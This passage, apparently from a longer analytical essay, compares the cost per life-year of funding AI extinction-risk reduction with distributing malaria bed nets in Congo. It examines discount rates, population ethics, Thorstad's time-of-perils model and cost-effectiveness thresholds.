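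AI safety may soon get much more money, since even a few per cent of the philanthropy that the AI boom could produce would far exceed the $50 million the field received in 2020. Jones's formula also has diminishing returns, but they set in so slowly that the first $100 billion is almost as effective per dollar as the first $1 billion.

Nets also have diminishing returns, but GiveWell can estimate the decline in cost-effectiveness province by province. Its larger grant reaches provinces where nets are less cost-effective than in the places it would fund first. GiveWell also worries that so much money will lead other funders to give less.

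Some work on AI might raise the risk, because research that makes AI systems more obedient also makes them more useful, and so more profitable to build quickly. Training with human feedback, for example, is now standard in commercial chatbots. Jones describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each thinks that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals. A grant that made one company safer could therefore strengthen its reasons to race. Similarly, biosecurity research on defending against a pathogen can teach people how to make one.

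Even a moderate chance of harm greatly raises the expected cost of saving a life. If a $3 billion programme had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1%, the expected cut would be only 0.2%. At a 3% risk, the cost per life would rise from $1,250 to $6,250, and nets would be the better buy. If harm and benefit were equally likely, the expected benefit would be zero at any level of spending. Nets can also do less good than expected, for instance if the extra campaigns overload Congo's malaria programme, but it is hard to see how they could cause more deaths than they prevent.

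### In defence of funding the work

Supporters of AI safety work can fairly reply that the formula leaves out benefits short of preventing extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, of which only 0.38 points were for extinction. If the other catastrophes killed 30% of people on average, and the same spending made them 1% less likely too, the superforecasters' cost per life would fall from over $9,000 to about $4,100, the same as for nets. The 30% is a guess, but the estimate should make some allowance for these catastrophes, just as an estimate for better health systems should include ordinary pandemics.

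The chance that a project will backfire is also a reason to choose carefully among projects in the field rather than avoid the field altogether. Research that makes models more capable has an obvious downside. There is much less downside to independent testing, or to disease surveillance that would catch a natural outbreak as readily as an engineered one.

Cheaper programmes are also possible. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention that in 2017 the office supporting the international ban on biological weapons had three staff and cost under $1 million a year, while the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban had a budget of about $77 million. Making the biological office ten times larger would cost about $1 billion over a century. If that achieved a relative cut in extinction risk of just 0.004%, it would reduce the risk as much per dollar as the $250 billion health systems. Many people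 who work on arms control find a cut of that size plausible, although nobody has measured this effect either.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend paying for more research on the risks before committing large sums on unreliable evidence. For AI, research on what it costs to reduce the risk would probably be more useful than more forecasts of the risk, because guesses about that cost differ by a factor of 900. A funder could pay for trials of specific safeguards, publish in advance what each safeguard should change, and stop funding those that change nothing. This would rule out some programmes that have no effect, though it wouldn't produce a cost per life-year comparable to GiveWell's.

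## Discounting future health

The estimates of $24 to $183 per life-year for AI work, and about $50 for nets, treat a year of life in 2090 as worth the same as a year of life in 2027. Most health economists would not. They mark down future costs and future health by a percentage for each year of delay, the discount rate. At a rate of r, a life-year t years from now counts for

1 ÷ (1 + r)^t

of a life-year today.

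| Years from now | Value of a life-year at 3% | Value at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 75 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.0000004 | 0.0006 |

At a 3% annual discount rate, one year of life today counts as much as 2.6 million years of life 500 years from now.

### The rates in use

*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that global health researchers generally discount both costs and health at 3%. National guidelines mostly discount health at between 1.5% and 5%. The 3% convention matches American guidance, according to *On discount rates for economic evaluations in global health* (Haacker, Hallett and Atun). *System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control*, a study of Malawi, also reports its results at 5% because poor countries may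 grow faster than rich ones.

WHO's cost-effectiveness programme, WHO-CHOICE, used to recommend discounting both costs and health at 3%. It now presents two sets of results, one with health discounted at 3% and one with health undiscounted. Its researchers say in *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting* that they did not want to take sides.

The Global Burden of Disease study discounted at 3% until its 2010 edition, which dropped both discounting and the age weights that had made years lived in childhood and old age count for less. Christopher Murray, who now co-chairs the Lancet Commission that ranked AI, had called the 3% rate "entirely arbitrary" in a 1997 paper he co-wrote. *To Discount or Not to Discount?* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) recounts that it was the lowest rate some economists would accept and the highest that others would. The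 Commission's forecast of 246 billion DALYs by 2100 also appears to be undiscounted, since 75 years of disease at the 2023 level would come to only about 83 billion if discounted at 3%.

Age weights would matter for a comparison with bed nets, which mostly save young children. Solberg and Gamlund suggest replacing age weights with a weight based on how strongly a person is psychologically connected to their future. An infant's death would then count as about 43 lost years instead of 86.

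In early 2026 British officials were using two different discount rates for health. NICE discounts costs and QALYs at 3.5%, but allows 1.5% in exceptional cases, mainly for treatments that might cure people permanently (Maloney and Afentou, *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*). The finance ministry's rules for public projects discount money at 3.5% but health at 1.5% (HM Treasury, *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance*, 2026).

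*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended a 3% discount rate for everything, including health. Analysts would first convert health into money and could let the monetary value of health grow by about 2% a year, so the effective discount rate for health would be about 1%. According to the radio station WDEZ, the Treasury announced ahead of the October 2026 budget that it would cut its standard rate to 3%.

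### Which reasons apply to health

The Treasury's 3.5% comes from a formula named after the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, with one term added for catastrophes:

r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is pure time preference, which is how much less people value a benefit just because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and μ measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. L is an allowance for catastrophic risk. With the Treasury's figures, the discount rate is 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%.

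When μ is 1, an extra £100 is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. At 2% growth, incomes double in about 35 years, so £100 will do half as much good then as now. This is a good reason to discount money, but a year of life doesn't become less valuable to people because they are richer. HM Treasury therefore leaves μg out of the discount rate for health, leaving 1.5%.

Fleurbaey and Zuber think this is too simple. Suppose a person's well-being is the length of their life multiplied by how good their income makes each year. An extra year is then worth more to a rich person than to a poor one, and if later generations are richer, their health should count for more than ours. But a government that gives priority to the worse off will favour people alive today, who have less money and shorter lives. Combining the two effects gives

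health discount rate = a·g_l + (a − 1)·g_u

where a is the strength of the priority for the worse off, g_l is the growth rate of lifespans and g_u is the growth rate of the benefit people get from their consumption. With no priority for the worse off (a = 0), the rate is negative. With a = 1, it equals the growth of lifespans, which was about 0.7% a year over the last century and will probably be slower in this one. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest testing a rate of around 1%.

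This argument is harder to apply to extinction. It supports discounting future health because people in the future are expected to live longer than we do, but someone who dies at 20 in an AI disaster in 2046 will have had a much shorter life than most people who die today.

### A near danger and a distant future

Discounting also reduces the value of bed nets. A young child saved today has about 80 years left to live, which count as only 30 at a 3% discount rate. The average person now alive has about 50 years left, which count as about 26. Discounting therefore removes more than 60% of the loss from a child's death, compared with about half of the loss to people now alive from an immediate extinction.

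The next table discounts the estimates for the $3 billion AI programme and for nets at 3%. It assumes that funders pay the full cost now and that the world's population will have the same size and age structure as today whenever the disaster comes.

| Programme | No discounting | 3%, disaster now | 3%, disaster in 20 years | 3%, disaster in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI work, AI specialists' risk | $24 | $47 | $86 | $208 |
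| AI work, superforecasters' risk | $183 | $356 | $642 | $1,560 |
| Nets in Congo | about $50 | $136 | $136 | $136 |

At the specialists' 3% risk estimate, AI work costs less per life-year than nets if the disaster would come within about 35 years. Nets cost less in every column at the superforecasters' 0.4%. So if the danger lies within two decades, discounting hardly affects the choice, which depends on the probability of extinction and the price of reducing that probability.

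The case based on distant generations is much more sensitive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 10^16 life-years are spread over the next 1.6 million years. At 3%, even an endless future at 8.2 billion life-years a year adds up to only

8.2 billion ÷ 0.03 ≈ 273 billion life-years.

People now alive account for about 211 billion of these, so everyone born later adds less than a third to the loss. Without discounting, counting later generations multiplies the loss about 24,000-fold. Whether to count people not yet born is a separate question from discounting, but at 3% the answer makes little difference.

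### One rate for costs and health, or two

The usual argument for a single rate is that a health ministry could invest its money instead of spending it now. If it puts €100 into a bond that pays 2%, it will have €102 next year and can buy more health with it. *Discounting in Economic Evaluations* (Attema, Brouwer and Claxton, 2018) explains that this suggests a ministry can trade health across time through money, so health should have the same discount rate as money.

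Two older arguments also support discounting health at the same rate as costs. A programme that costs $1,000 and saves ten life-years costs $100 per life-year. If the ministry runs it in 20 years instead and discounts both costs and health at 3%, the figure is still $100. If it discounts only the costs, the figure falls to $55. Weinstein and Stason objected that two programmes identical except in timing should have equal priority. Keeler and Cretin found that when only costs are discounted, every further year of delay makes the programme look cheaper, down to $5 per life-year after a century, so the ministry should put it off for ever. This result is now called the postponement paradox.

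Attema and colleagues reply that the consistency argument assumes the monetary value of a life-year stays constant. If people become willing to pay more for health as they grow richer, a lower discount rate for health can account for this. However, John, Koerber and Schad (2019) say in *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs* that there is no empirical evidence of this rise in value. Attema and colleagues also note that the Netherlands, and Britain before 2004, discounted health at a lower rate than costs, and neither postponed its programmes indefinitely.

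Fleurbaey and Zuber answer the paradox by converting the health gain into money. If the discount rates are 3% for costs and 1% for health, the money value of a life-year must be rising by about 2% a year. The money value of a delayed benefit therefore grows by 2% a year but loses 3% to discounting, so waiting forever can't be best. Waiting for a while can still be better than starting now. If the ten life-years in the example are worth $2,000 today, the best time to start is about 21 years from now. With a zero rate for health, the paradox returns in full, though they argue that each postponement would leave people today worse off and strengthen their claim to help.

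The paradox assumes that the same health gain will still be available later, which makes it less of a problem for AI. A programme to prevent an extinction that might happen in 15 years is useless if it starts in 20 years.

Murray and his co-author thought the only strong argument for discounting health was a puzzle about eradicating diseases. Eradication prevents cases every year forever, so without discounting, its benefit is infinite. Even a small chance of success would then justify spending the whole health budget on it and leaving today's patients untreated. Preventing extinction raises the same difficulty, with future lives in place of future cases.

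Fleurbaey and Zuber offer two replies to the puzzle. First, moving a dollar from eradication to treatment would probably delay eradication only a little. Second, humanity won't last forever, so the benefit of eradication is finite. The first reply doesn't apply to extinction, because even a short delay in preventing it could be fatal. The second does apply, but the finite benefit could still be enormous. The burden study's researchers accepted the puzzle when they dropped discounting. They argued that fairness, rather than an artificial discount rate, should limit how much today's patients give up.

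### The case against impatience

Ramsey himself rejected pure time preference, the practice of valuing later enjoyments less merely because they are later, and in 1928 called it "ethically indefensible". The philosopher Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. He argued that if someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the injury is as bad in a hundred years as it would be tomorrow. He accepted that later effects are often less certain, or fall on richer people, but thought we should discount for those reasons only where they apply. Toby Ord applied this reasoning to extinction in his 2020 book. He also rejected the wealth effect, because extinction takes away whole lives rather than extra income for rich people, and so kept only the chance of catastrophe as a reason to discount.

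The Treasury partly agrees. Its guidance cites the Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, which rejected pure time preference for decisions that irreversibly transfer a lot of wealth from future people to present ones. Analysts must therefore repeat their calculations with δ set to zero for projects with effects beyond 50 years.

An impatience rate of 0.5% a year has little effect within a lifetime, since a life-year 75 years away still counts for 0.69 of a present one. But after 1,000 years a life-year counts for only 0.007, and after 5,000 years for about one part in 70 billion. No plausible number of future people could offset this discounting for long.

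Freeman and Groom would keep the 0.5%, based on expert opinion and the best available evidence, though they admit that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. Some economists also fear that without impatience, people today would have to make extreme sacrifices for their many successors. Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that giving priority to the worse off already guards against this, because sacrifices would make people today poorer and so give them a stronger claim to priority.

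### Rates that fall with time

When economists aren't sure which discount rate is right, using the middle one undervalues the distant future. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After 100 years, a life-year counts for 0.37 at the lower rate and 0.008 at the higher one. The average is 0.19, which corresponds to a steady rate of 1.7% rather than the middle rate of 3%. After 500 years the equivalent rate is 1.1%, because over such long periods almost all the remaining value comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right.

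For this reason, HM Treasury's guidance lowers its discount rate for health from 1.5% to 1.286% after 30 years and to 1.071% after 75. A life-year a century away counts for 0.28 of a life-year today, compared with 0.05 at a constant 3%. But since 2018 the Treasury has ended its present-value calculations at 125 years, so an appraisal done today gives no weight to people born after about 2151, whatever the rate.

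In a survey for their review, Freeman and Groom asked what discount rate the Treasury should use for risk-free projects. The median answer was 2% for benefits ten years away and 1.5% for benefits a century away. Freeman and Groom advise against using any standard rate beyond 125 years, because small errors in the rate compound. A life-year 500 years away is worth nearly 140 times as much at 1% as at 2%. For such long projects, they recommend describing the effects on people's welfare directly.

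### Extinction as a reason to discount

A hospital can't help anyone in 2100 if humanity is extinct by then. If the yearly chance of extinction is p, the probability that humanity survives for t years is (1 − p)^t, which works almost exactly like a discount rate of p. The Stern Review used 0.1% a year, which implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction within a century. This reason for discounting doesn't depend on impatience, and Parfit's objection doesn't apply to it.

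The Treasury's allowance for catastrophic risk, L, is 1% a year. Freeman and Groom say that L combines existential risk with individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. If L were all extinction risk, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. The 2022 tournament's estimates for extinction from all causes by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, or roughly 0.01% and 0.08% a year.

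If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and future health is not discounted for any other reason, humanity can expect to last another 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years. At today's population, that is 8.2 trillion life-years, or 20 times as many as people now alive have left. If the risk is 0.01% a year, it is 200 times as many. Discounting only for extinction risk therefore gives most of the weight to later generations.

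Building a hospital does not change p, the annual risk of extinction, but a programme against extinction is meant to lower it, so a fixed discount rate gives the wrong answer. Suppose AI safety work permanently cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.09% a year. Humanity's expected future would grow from 1,000 years to 1,111. An analyst who used a 0.1% rate both with and without the programme would find no benefit, because the chance of survival appears only in the rate. Another analyst might count the improved chance of survival in each year and then also discount at 0.1%, which would count the risk twice and give a gain of 26 years instead of 111. The correct method is to take extinction out of the discount rate and estimate the probability of survival directly, with and without the programme.

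A fixed rate also implies that the risk never changes, but many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger in the next few decades. Suppose the risk of extinction is 3% over the next 20 years and 0.01% a year after that. Humanity can then expect about 9,700 more years. If an analyst instead converts the 3% into a yearly rate of 0.15% and applies it forever, the expected future is only about 660 years.

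The value of preventing extinction now also depends on later risk. If the risk stayed at 1% a year forever, humanity could expect to survive only another century, and preventing an immediate extinction would save about 820 billion life-years, just twice the number that people now alive have left. So someone who thinks humanity will always be in great danger has less reason to pay for a one-off reduction in risk than someone who expects the danger to pass.

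Freeman and Groom recommend a lower discount rate, 1.5%, for projects that work like insurance for society, such as pandemic preparedness. These projects do the most good when a disaster has made people poor, and extra money is worth more to poor people. Safeguards against AI catastrophes that leave survivors could qualify for the same reason. The insurance argument does not apply to preventing extinction, which would leave no survivors to become poorer.

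## Whether people who are never born count as a loss

Without discounting, nearly all of the loss from extinction falls on people who would have been born later. DALYs leave that loss out because they count only illness and early death, which people who are never born don't experience.

The table compares two futures, in billions of DALYs. It starts from the Lancet Commission's central forecast of 246 billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, which Dockrill reports, and spreads it evenly over the period. It also assumes that extinction in 2050 would mean losing the same 410 billion life-years as extinction today.

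| Period | Humanity survives | Extinction in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2050, ordinary disease and injury | 82 | 82 |
| 2050, deaths from extinction | 0 | 410 |
| 2050–2100, ordinary disease and injury | 164 | 0 |
| Total to 2100 | 246 | 492 |

Extinction doubles the total DALYs to 2100, so over this period the metric counts it as worse, as expected. But in 2060 alone, the surviving world would have 3.3 billion DALYs and the empty one would have none. If the forecast continued at the same rate, the surviving world's total would overtake the extinction total in about 2175, and over any longer period extinction would reduce the measured burden of disease.

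The paradox is clearest when nobody dies early. Suppose a virus made everyone infertile but did no other damage. DALYs would count the distress of childless couples and the effects of poor care on the last old people. Humanity would be gone after about a century, and the measured burden would be zero from then on.

This also affects actual rankings, because slower population growth accounts for part of the Commission's large figure for education. At current rates, the world loses about 0.34 DALYs per person per year, or roughly 25 over a lifetime of 73 years. One fewer birth therefore removes about 25 DALYs from the future total, half as many as preventing the death of an average living person. Schooling has many other benefits, but the Commission's figure of 16.1 billion DALYs for education combines the effects of better health and fewer births.

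Counting healthy years lived, instead of healthy years lost, would fix the paradox, because extinction would then cost every healthy year that might have followed. But this measure can reward population growth even when average health falls. A country of 10 million people in 90% of full health has 9 million healthy years a year. If its population doubled and average health fell to 50%, it would have 10 million, which the measure would count as an improvement. A ban on contraception could therefore count as a successful health programme. Averages per person avoid both problems while people exist, but they cannot be calculated after extinction.

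### Whose loss it would be

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who are never conceived can't be made worse off, so their absence isn't a loss to anyone. *Ethics of existential risk*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the philosopher Jan Narveson as denying that such people matter morally. Extinction is still terrible on this view because, as the article points out, a catastrophe would cut short every life now being lived.

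On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, whoever has it. Creating a person who lives happily for 50 years is therefore as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone already alive, and the loss from extinction includes the well-being of every later generation as well as ours.

The hardest case for the total view is a choice between a small population with very good lives and a much larger one with lives barely worth living. If the first has ten billion people with 80 units of well-being each, and the second has a trillion people with one unit each, the totals are 800 billion and 1,000 billion units, so the larger population is better on the total view. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

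Parfit also described the hardest case for person-affecting views, a policy that makes life easier now but leaves the people of 2200 with short, difficult lives that are still worth living. Because the policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, the people of 2200 would not have existed without it. It makes none of them worse off, yet most of us would say that adopting it was wrong.

One commenter on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argued that almost anything we do changes the identities of everybody not yet conceived, so hardly any particular future person "will exist anyway". A person-affecting view that covers future people would therefore have to cover whoever ends up existing. Gregory Lewis, who wrote the post, agreed but admitted that this is "easier said than done".

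Philosophers have proposed many compromises, such as averaging well-being or counting only lives above some level. According to Greaves, in *Population axiology*, all existing theories face serious objections, and a series of impossibility theorems shows that no theory can satisfy every condition on certain lists of plausible-looking conditions. Anyone who chooses a theory, including a health agency, therefore has to give up something that seemed obvious.

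Many people also think it wrong to create a child who will certainly suffer terribly, but see no duty to create a happy one. Applied strictly, this asymmetry implies that someone who expects humanity to last long enough should hope for extinction. If 1% of people have miserable lives, a population of 8.2 billion has 82 million miserable life-years each year, while the good life-years of people not yet born count for nothing. If one miserable year is as bad as the loss of one good year, then after 5,000 years the misery outweighs the 410 billion life-years that extinction would take from people alive today.

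A commenter on Lewis's post drew much the same conclusion, though surviving humans might instead relieve the suffering of wild animals. Most people who share the intuition would rather weaken it, for example by letting happy future lives offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that. This removes the argument for extinction, but also most of the extra reason to prevent it.

On the total view, people never being born is a loss only if their lives would have been good on balance. Another commenter doubted that the average life is worth living even now. Lewis replied that in the World Values Survey published in 2014, Egypt was the only country where fewer than half the respondents said they were happy or very happy, although many poorer countries had no data. The commenter answered that evolution may have made us overrate our own lives. Surveys can't settle this, and they can't measure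 how good people's lives will be in a million years.

### What health agencies already do

Health agencies don't count a birth that never happens as a death. If a contraception programme prevents 1,000 unwanted pregnancies, no agency records a loss of 73,000 life-years. Solberg and Gamlund defend this distinction by arguing that a loss must be a loss to someone, and when a couple uses contraception, there is no such person.

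Agencies disagree about when a death starts to count as a loss. Solberg and Gamlund found that the Global Burden of Disease study counted 86 DALYs for a death just after birth and none for a death just before it. But *How are maternal and fetal outcomes incorporated when measuring benefits of interventions*, a review of pregnancy-care studies, found that most studies that included the fetus treated a stillbirth as the loss of an entire lifetime of QALYs, a larger loss than any other death.

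Infertility treatment is closer to the question of extinction because its purpose is to create people. *Does in vitro fertilization (IVF) treatment provide good value for money?* explains that economists designed QALYs and DALYs for people who already exist, so here they can measure only the health of the would-be parents. *Valuing infertility treatment* describes the health economist Luyten's proposal that analysts count a future person's QALYs only if that person would exist whichever treatment is chosen. Analysts following this rule would count a baby's QALYs when evaluating better care in pregnancy, but not when evaluating the IVF that led to the baby's conception.

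An agency that followed Luyten's rule would count only people whose lives the disaster would cut short. If AI would cause extinction in 2050 without prevention, the agency would count a child born in 2040 who would die in the disaster, but no one born after 2050, because those people would exist only if prevention succeeded.

Some evaluators avoid the question. *Systematic review of economic evaluations in thalassaemia screening programmes globally* suggests this is one reason studies of screening for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, report no cost per QALY. Calculating one would mean comparing living with the disease to never being born.

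An agency that counted unborn people when assessing extinction would have to explain why it doesn't count them elsewhere. If each prevented birth counted as a loss of 73 life-years, preventing 1,000 unwanted pregnancies would cancel the benefit of about $3.7 million spent on bed nets in Congo. Greaves observes in *Repugnant Interventions* that people who look for the best ways to do good commonly favour both child survival and family planning. Counting unborn people elsewhere would also raise the value of ordinary life-saving. The Economist reports that for every 100 people killed on the roads, society loses 32 potential children. If the agency added future generations only to its AI entry, that entry would grow about 24,000-fold while the entries for road safety and malaria stayed the same.

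One respectable reason to treat extinction as a special case is that it would leave no next generation, whereas contraception only affects how large that generation is. Many people care that humanity continues, along with its languages, science and traditions, but don't care whether there are eight billion people or four billion. That concern doesn't grow with the number of people who might live, so it doesn't support multiplying by 10^16.

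### How many people there might be

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10^16 life-years requires about ten billion people to be living on Earth at any time for about a million years. Nick Bostrom used 10^16 as a number of lives. He supposed that one billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and that each person lives for a century, which gives 10^18 life-years. On his assumptions, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

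The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that such figures estimate how many people the Earth could hold, not how many will live. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3. Once that average falls below about two, population shrinks, as it is already set to do in most rich countries. The economists Geruso and Spears projected that if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people would ever be born after us. At 80 years each, 30 billion people would live 2.4 trillion life-years, about six times the years that people now alive have left. This would add greatly to the loss from extinction, but 10^16 is more than 4,000 times larger.

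Some people expect high-fertility groups to become a growing share of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling fast in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. Both points are good evidence about the next century or two, but much weaker evidence about the millennia after that. Even a 1% chance that ten billion people live on Earth for a million years adds an expected 10^14 life-years, 40 times Geruso and Spears's projection. So demographic evidence alone can't rule out enormous expected totals unless it shows that such a future is extremely unlikely.

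### The risk in every later century

Thorstad's other objection concerns how long humanity will last. To last a million years, humanity has to survive 10,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction is 1% in each century, the chance of doing so is effectively zero. Even at 0.1%, it is about 1 in 22,000. The risk would have to average about 0.007% a century for humanity to have an even chance of lasting that long.

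The next table gives the expected number of life-years if ten billion people live on Earth until extinction or for a million years, whichever comes first.

| Extinction risk in every century | Expected life-years |
|---|---|
| None | 10^16 |
| 0.1% | 10^15 |
| 1% | 10^14 |
| 20% | 4 × 10^12 |

Anyone who uses 10^16 is therefore assuming that extinction is almost impossible in later centuries, though people who cite such numbers often think it quite likely this century. Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century.

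Lowering this century's risk does nothing, by itself, about the risk in the next. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works out what this implies, using a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose each century of human life has value v and the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v now and an expected v(1 − r) ÷ r later, which add up to v ÷ r. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through by f × r. The programme is therefore worth

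f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk has cancelled out. The table shows why, for a programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk in every century | This century's risk after the cut | Extra chance of survival | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 points | 5 | 0.1 centuries |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 50 | 0.1 centuries |
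| 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.02 points | 500 | 0.1 centuries |

In this model, a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but also shortens the future that would be saved, and the two effects cancel out. Completely removing this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of human life, however long humanity might otherwise last.

A century of ten billion people is still a trillion life-years. A 1% relative cut in AI risk gains 1% of those life-years, multiplied by AI's share of the total risk. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimates were 6% for total risk and 3% for AI risk, so AI's share is one half and the gain is five billion life-years. If the cut costs $3 billion, that is $0.60 per life-year. With the superforecasters' estimates of 1% for total risk and 0.4% for AI risk, it is $0.75 per life-year.

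So when future people count and the risk stays constant, the disagreement about probability hardly affects the choice between AI work and nets, although it decided that choice when only present people counted. The price of reducing the risk still matters just as much. At Jones's price of $900 billion for a 1% cut, AI work would cost $180 per life-year by the experts' figures, against about $50 for nets. Even this comparison is too favourable to AI work, because it leaves out the descendants of the children whom nets save.

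In Thorstad's model, counting later generations multiplies the value of AI work by perhaps 40 if total risk is 6% a century, instead of by 24,000. This smaller multiplier doesn't show that AI work isn't cost-effective.

### Whether the danger will pass

The usual reply is that risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when they have invented the means to destroy themselves but not yet learned to control them. If we survive ours, we may be safe for a very long time.

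If the risk falls from 3% this century to 0.01% in every later century, surviving this century gives an expected future of about 10,000 centuries. A 1% relative cut in this century's risk then adds three expected centuries, or three trillion life-years, compared with ten billion if the risk stayed constant. A higher risk today also makes reducing it more valuable, because it doesn't imply a short future as it would under constant risk.

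But the danger has to pass quickly and almost completely. Thorstad's calculations assume a 20% risk during the perilous period. If that period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. The value falls to three centuries if the period lasts 20 centuries, and to 1.6 centuries if the period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1%.

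Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a large fall in risk. The present danger comes from new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But some countries already have more than 5% of the world's population, so Thorstad calculates that uniting the world would make extinction matter at most 20 times as much to their decision-makers, which is too little to reduce the risk that far. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century.

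Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. In Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the dangers from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from technology. Safety research can also create risks. For example, equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

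These replies are persuasive, but Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here. Advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by helping a single world authority to manage every other danger. Many people who worry about AI think humanity will either lose control of it fairly soon or have extremely capable help against later dangers. This is an odd hope to rely on, since such an authority might also bring the permanent loss of freedom that others fear. But if someone gives the idea even a 10% chance, a 1% cut in a 3% risk is worth an expected 300 billion life-years, 30 times its value under constant risk. The estimate then depends mostly on that 10%, which is even harder to check than the probability of extinction.

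### Counting only people alive now

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis asked how much of the case for reducing extinction risk would remain if none of these future people counted. Lewis started from the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. On those figures, the average person would lose 32.5 years in an extinction, for a total of 247 billion life-years.

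If the risk is 1% per century, spending $1 billion to cut one year's risk by 1% saves 247,000 expected life-years, at about $4,000 each. The post gives 330,000 because it uses a slightly larger cut in risk. Its simulation produced an average cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

Using a life expectancy of 70.5 makes these cost estimates a little too high. People who have reached 38 will on average live longer than that, because the average no longer includes those who died young. Correcting for this raises the life-years at stake to 410 billion and lowers the cost from $4,000 to about $2,400. Using the AI specialists' 3% instead of 1% lowers it further to about $800, which is still 16 times the cost of nets.

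If only people alive now count, the date of the disaster also matters. If everyone alive today lived to 86, about a fifth of their remaining life-years would fall more than 50 years from now. Preventing an extinction 50 years from now would therefore be worth about a fifth as much as preventing one today, even without discounting. Taken strictly, this view even excludes some of the children who will sleep under the Congo nets, because they have not been conceived yet.

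Few people would accept counting only those alive today. Lewis gives the example of planting a bomb set to go off in 1,000 years, which seems wrong even though none of its victims has been born yet. We can account for this by counting everyone alive when a disaster strikes, while still giving no weight to the generations who would have followed. The date of the disaster then matters much less, although an ageing population would have somewhat fewer years to lose.

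Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is probably not the best buy for someone who holds a person-affecting view, and thought we should be suspicious if it were. But it still compared well with the additional health care that rich countries pay for. Lewis argued that this should matter to people who can't decide between the two views, because work that is enormously valuable on one view is easier to justify if it is also good on the other.

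## Cost-effectiveness thresholds and willingness to pay

A cost-effectiveness threshold is the highest price a payer will accept for a year of healthy life. Thresholds vary widely between payers, so reducing extinction risk can look like poor value compared with bed nets but good value compared with the health care that rich countries buy. Some payers set their threshold by convention, but most health economists would rather estimate it from the health that the same money would have produced elsewhere.

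### A rule of thumb from 2001

The best-known convention uses multiples of GDP per person, which is a country's annual output divided by its population. In 2001 a WHO commission on economics and health argued that poor countries should invest far more in health, and valued a healthy year at up to three times a person's annual earnings to include leisure and freedom from pain as well as income. WHO-CHOICE turned this into a test. A programme was highly cost-effective if averting a DALY cost less than GDP per person, and cost-effective if it cost less than three times that amount.

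The test needs only one national statistic, and researchers in many countries adopted it. But it sets a value on health without accounting for what a country can afford. Where GDP is $800 per person, it allows up to $2,400 per DALY averted. Governments of low-income countries spend about $17 per person a year on health, according to CGD, so averting one DALY at that limit would use the annual health budget for 141 people. Far more programmes pass the test than such a government can pay for, and the test does not help it choose among them.

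In *Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds*, WHO staff Bertram, Lauer and De Joncheere (2016) likewise warned that the multiples ignore differences between countries and can lead to wrong decisions. They suggested considering what health a country gives up to pay for a programme, and weighing the programme's cost-effectiveness alongside its budget impact and feasibility.

### What a health budget gives up

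If a ministry's budget is fixed, money for a new programme has to come from an existing one, and the opportunity cost is the health that the existing programme would have produced. CGD cites new estimates by the health economist Jessica Ochalek in which the median low-income country averts a DALY for about $200 at its current level of spending, with a range from $78 to $695. A new programme that costs $1,000 per DALY averted would therefore lose about five healthy years elsewhere for each one it gained, though it could easily pass the GDP test.

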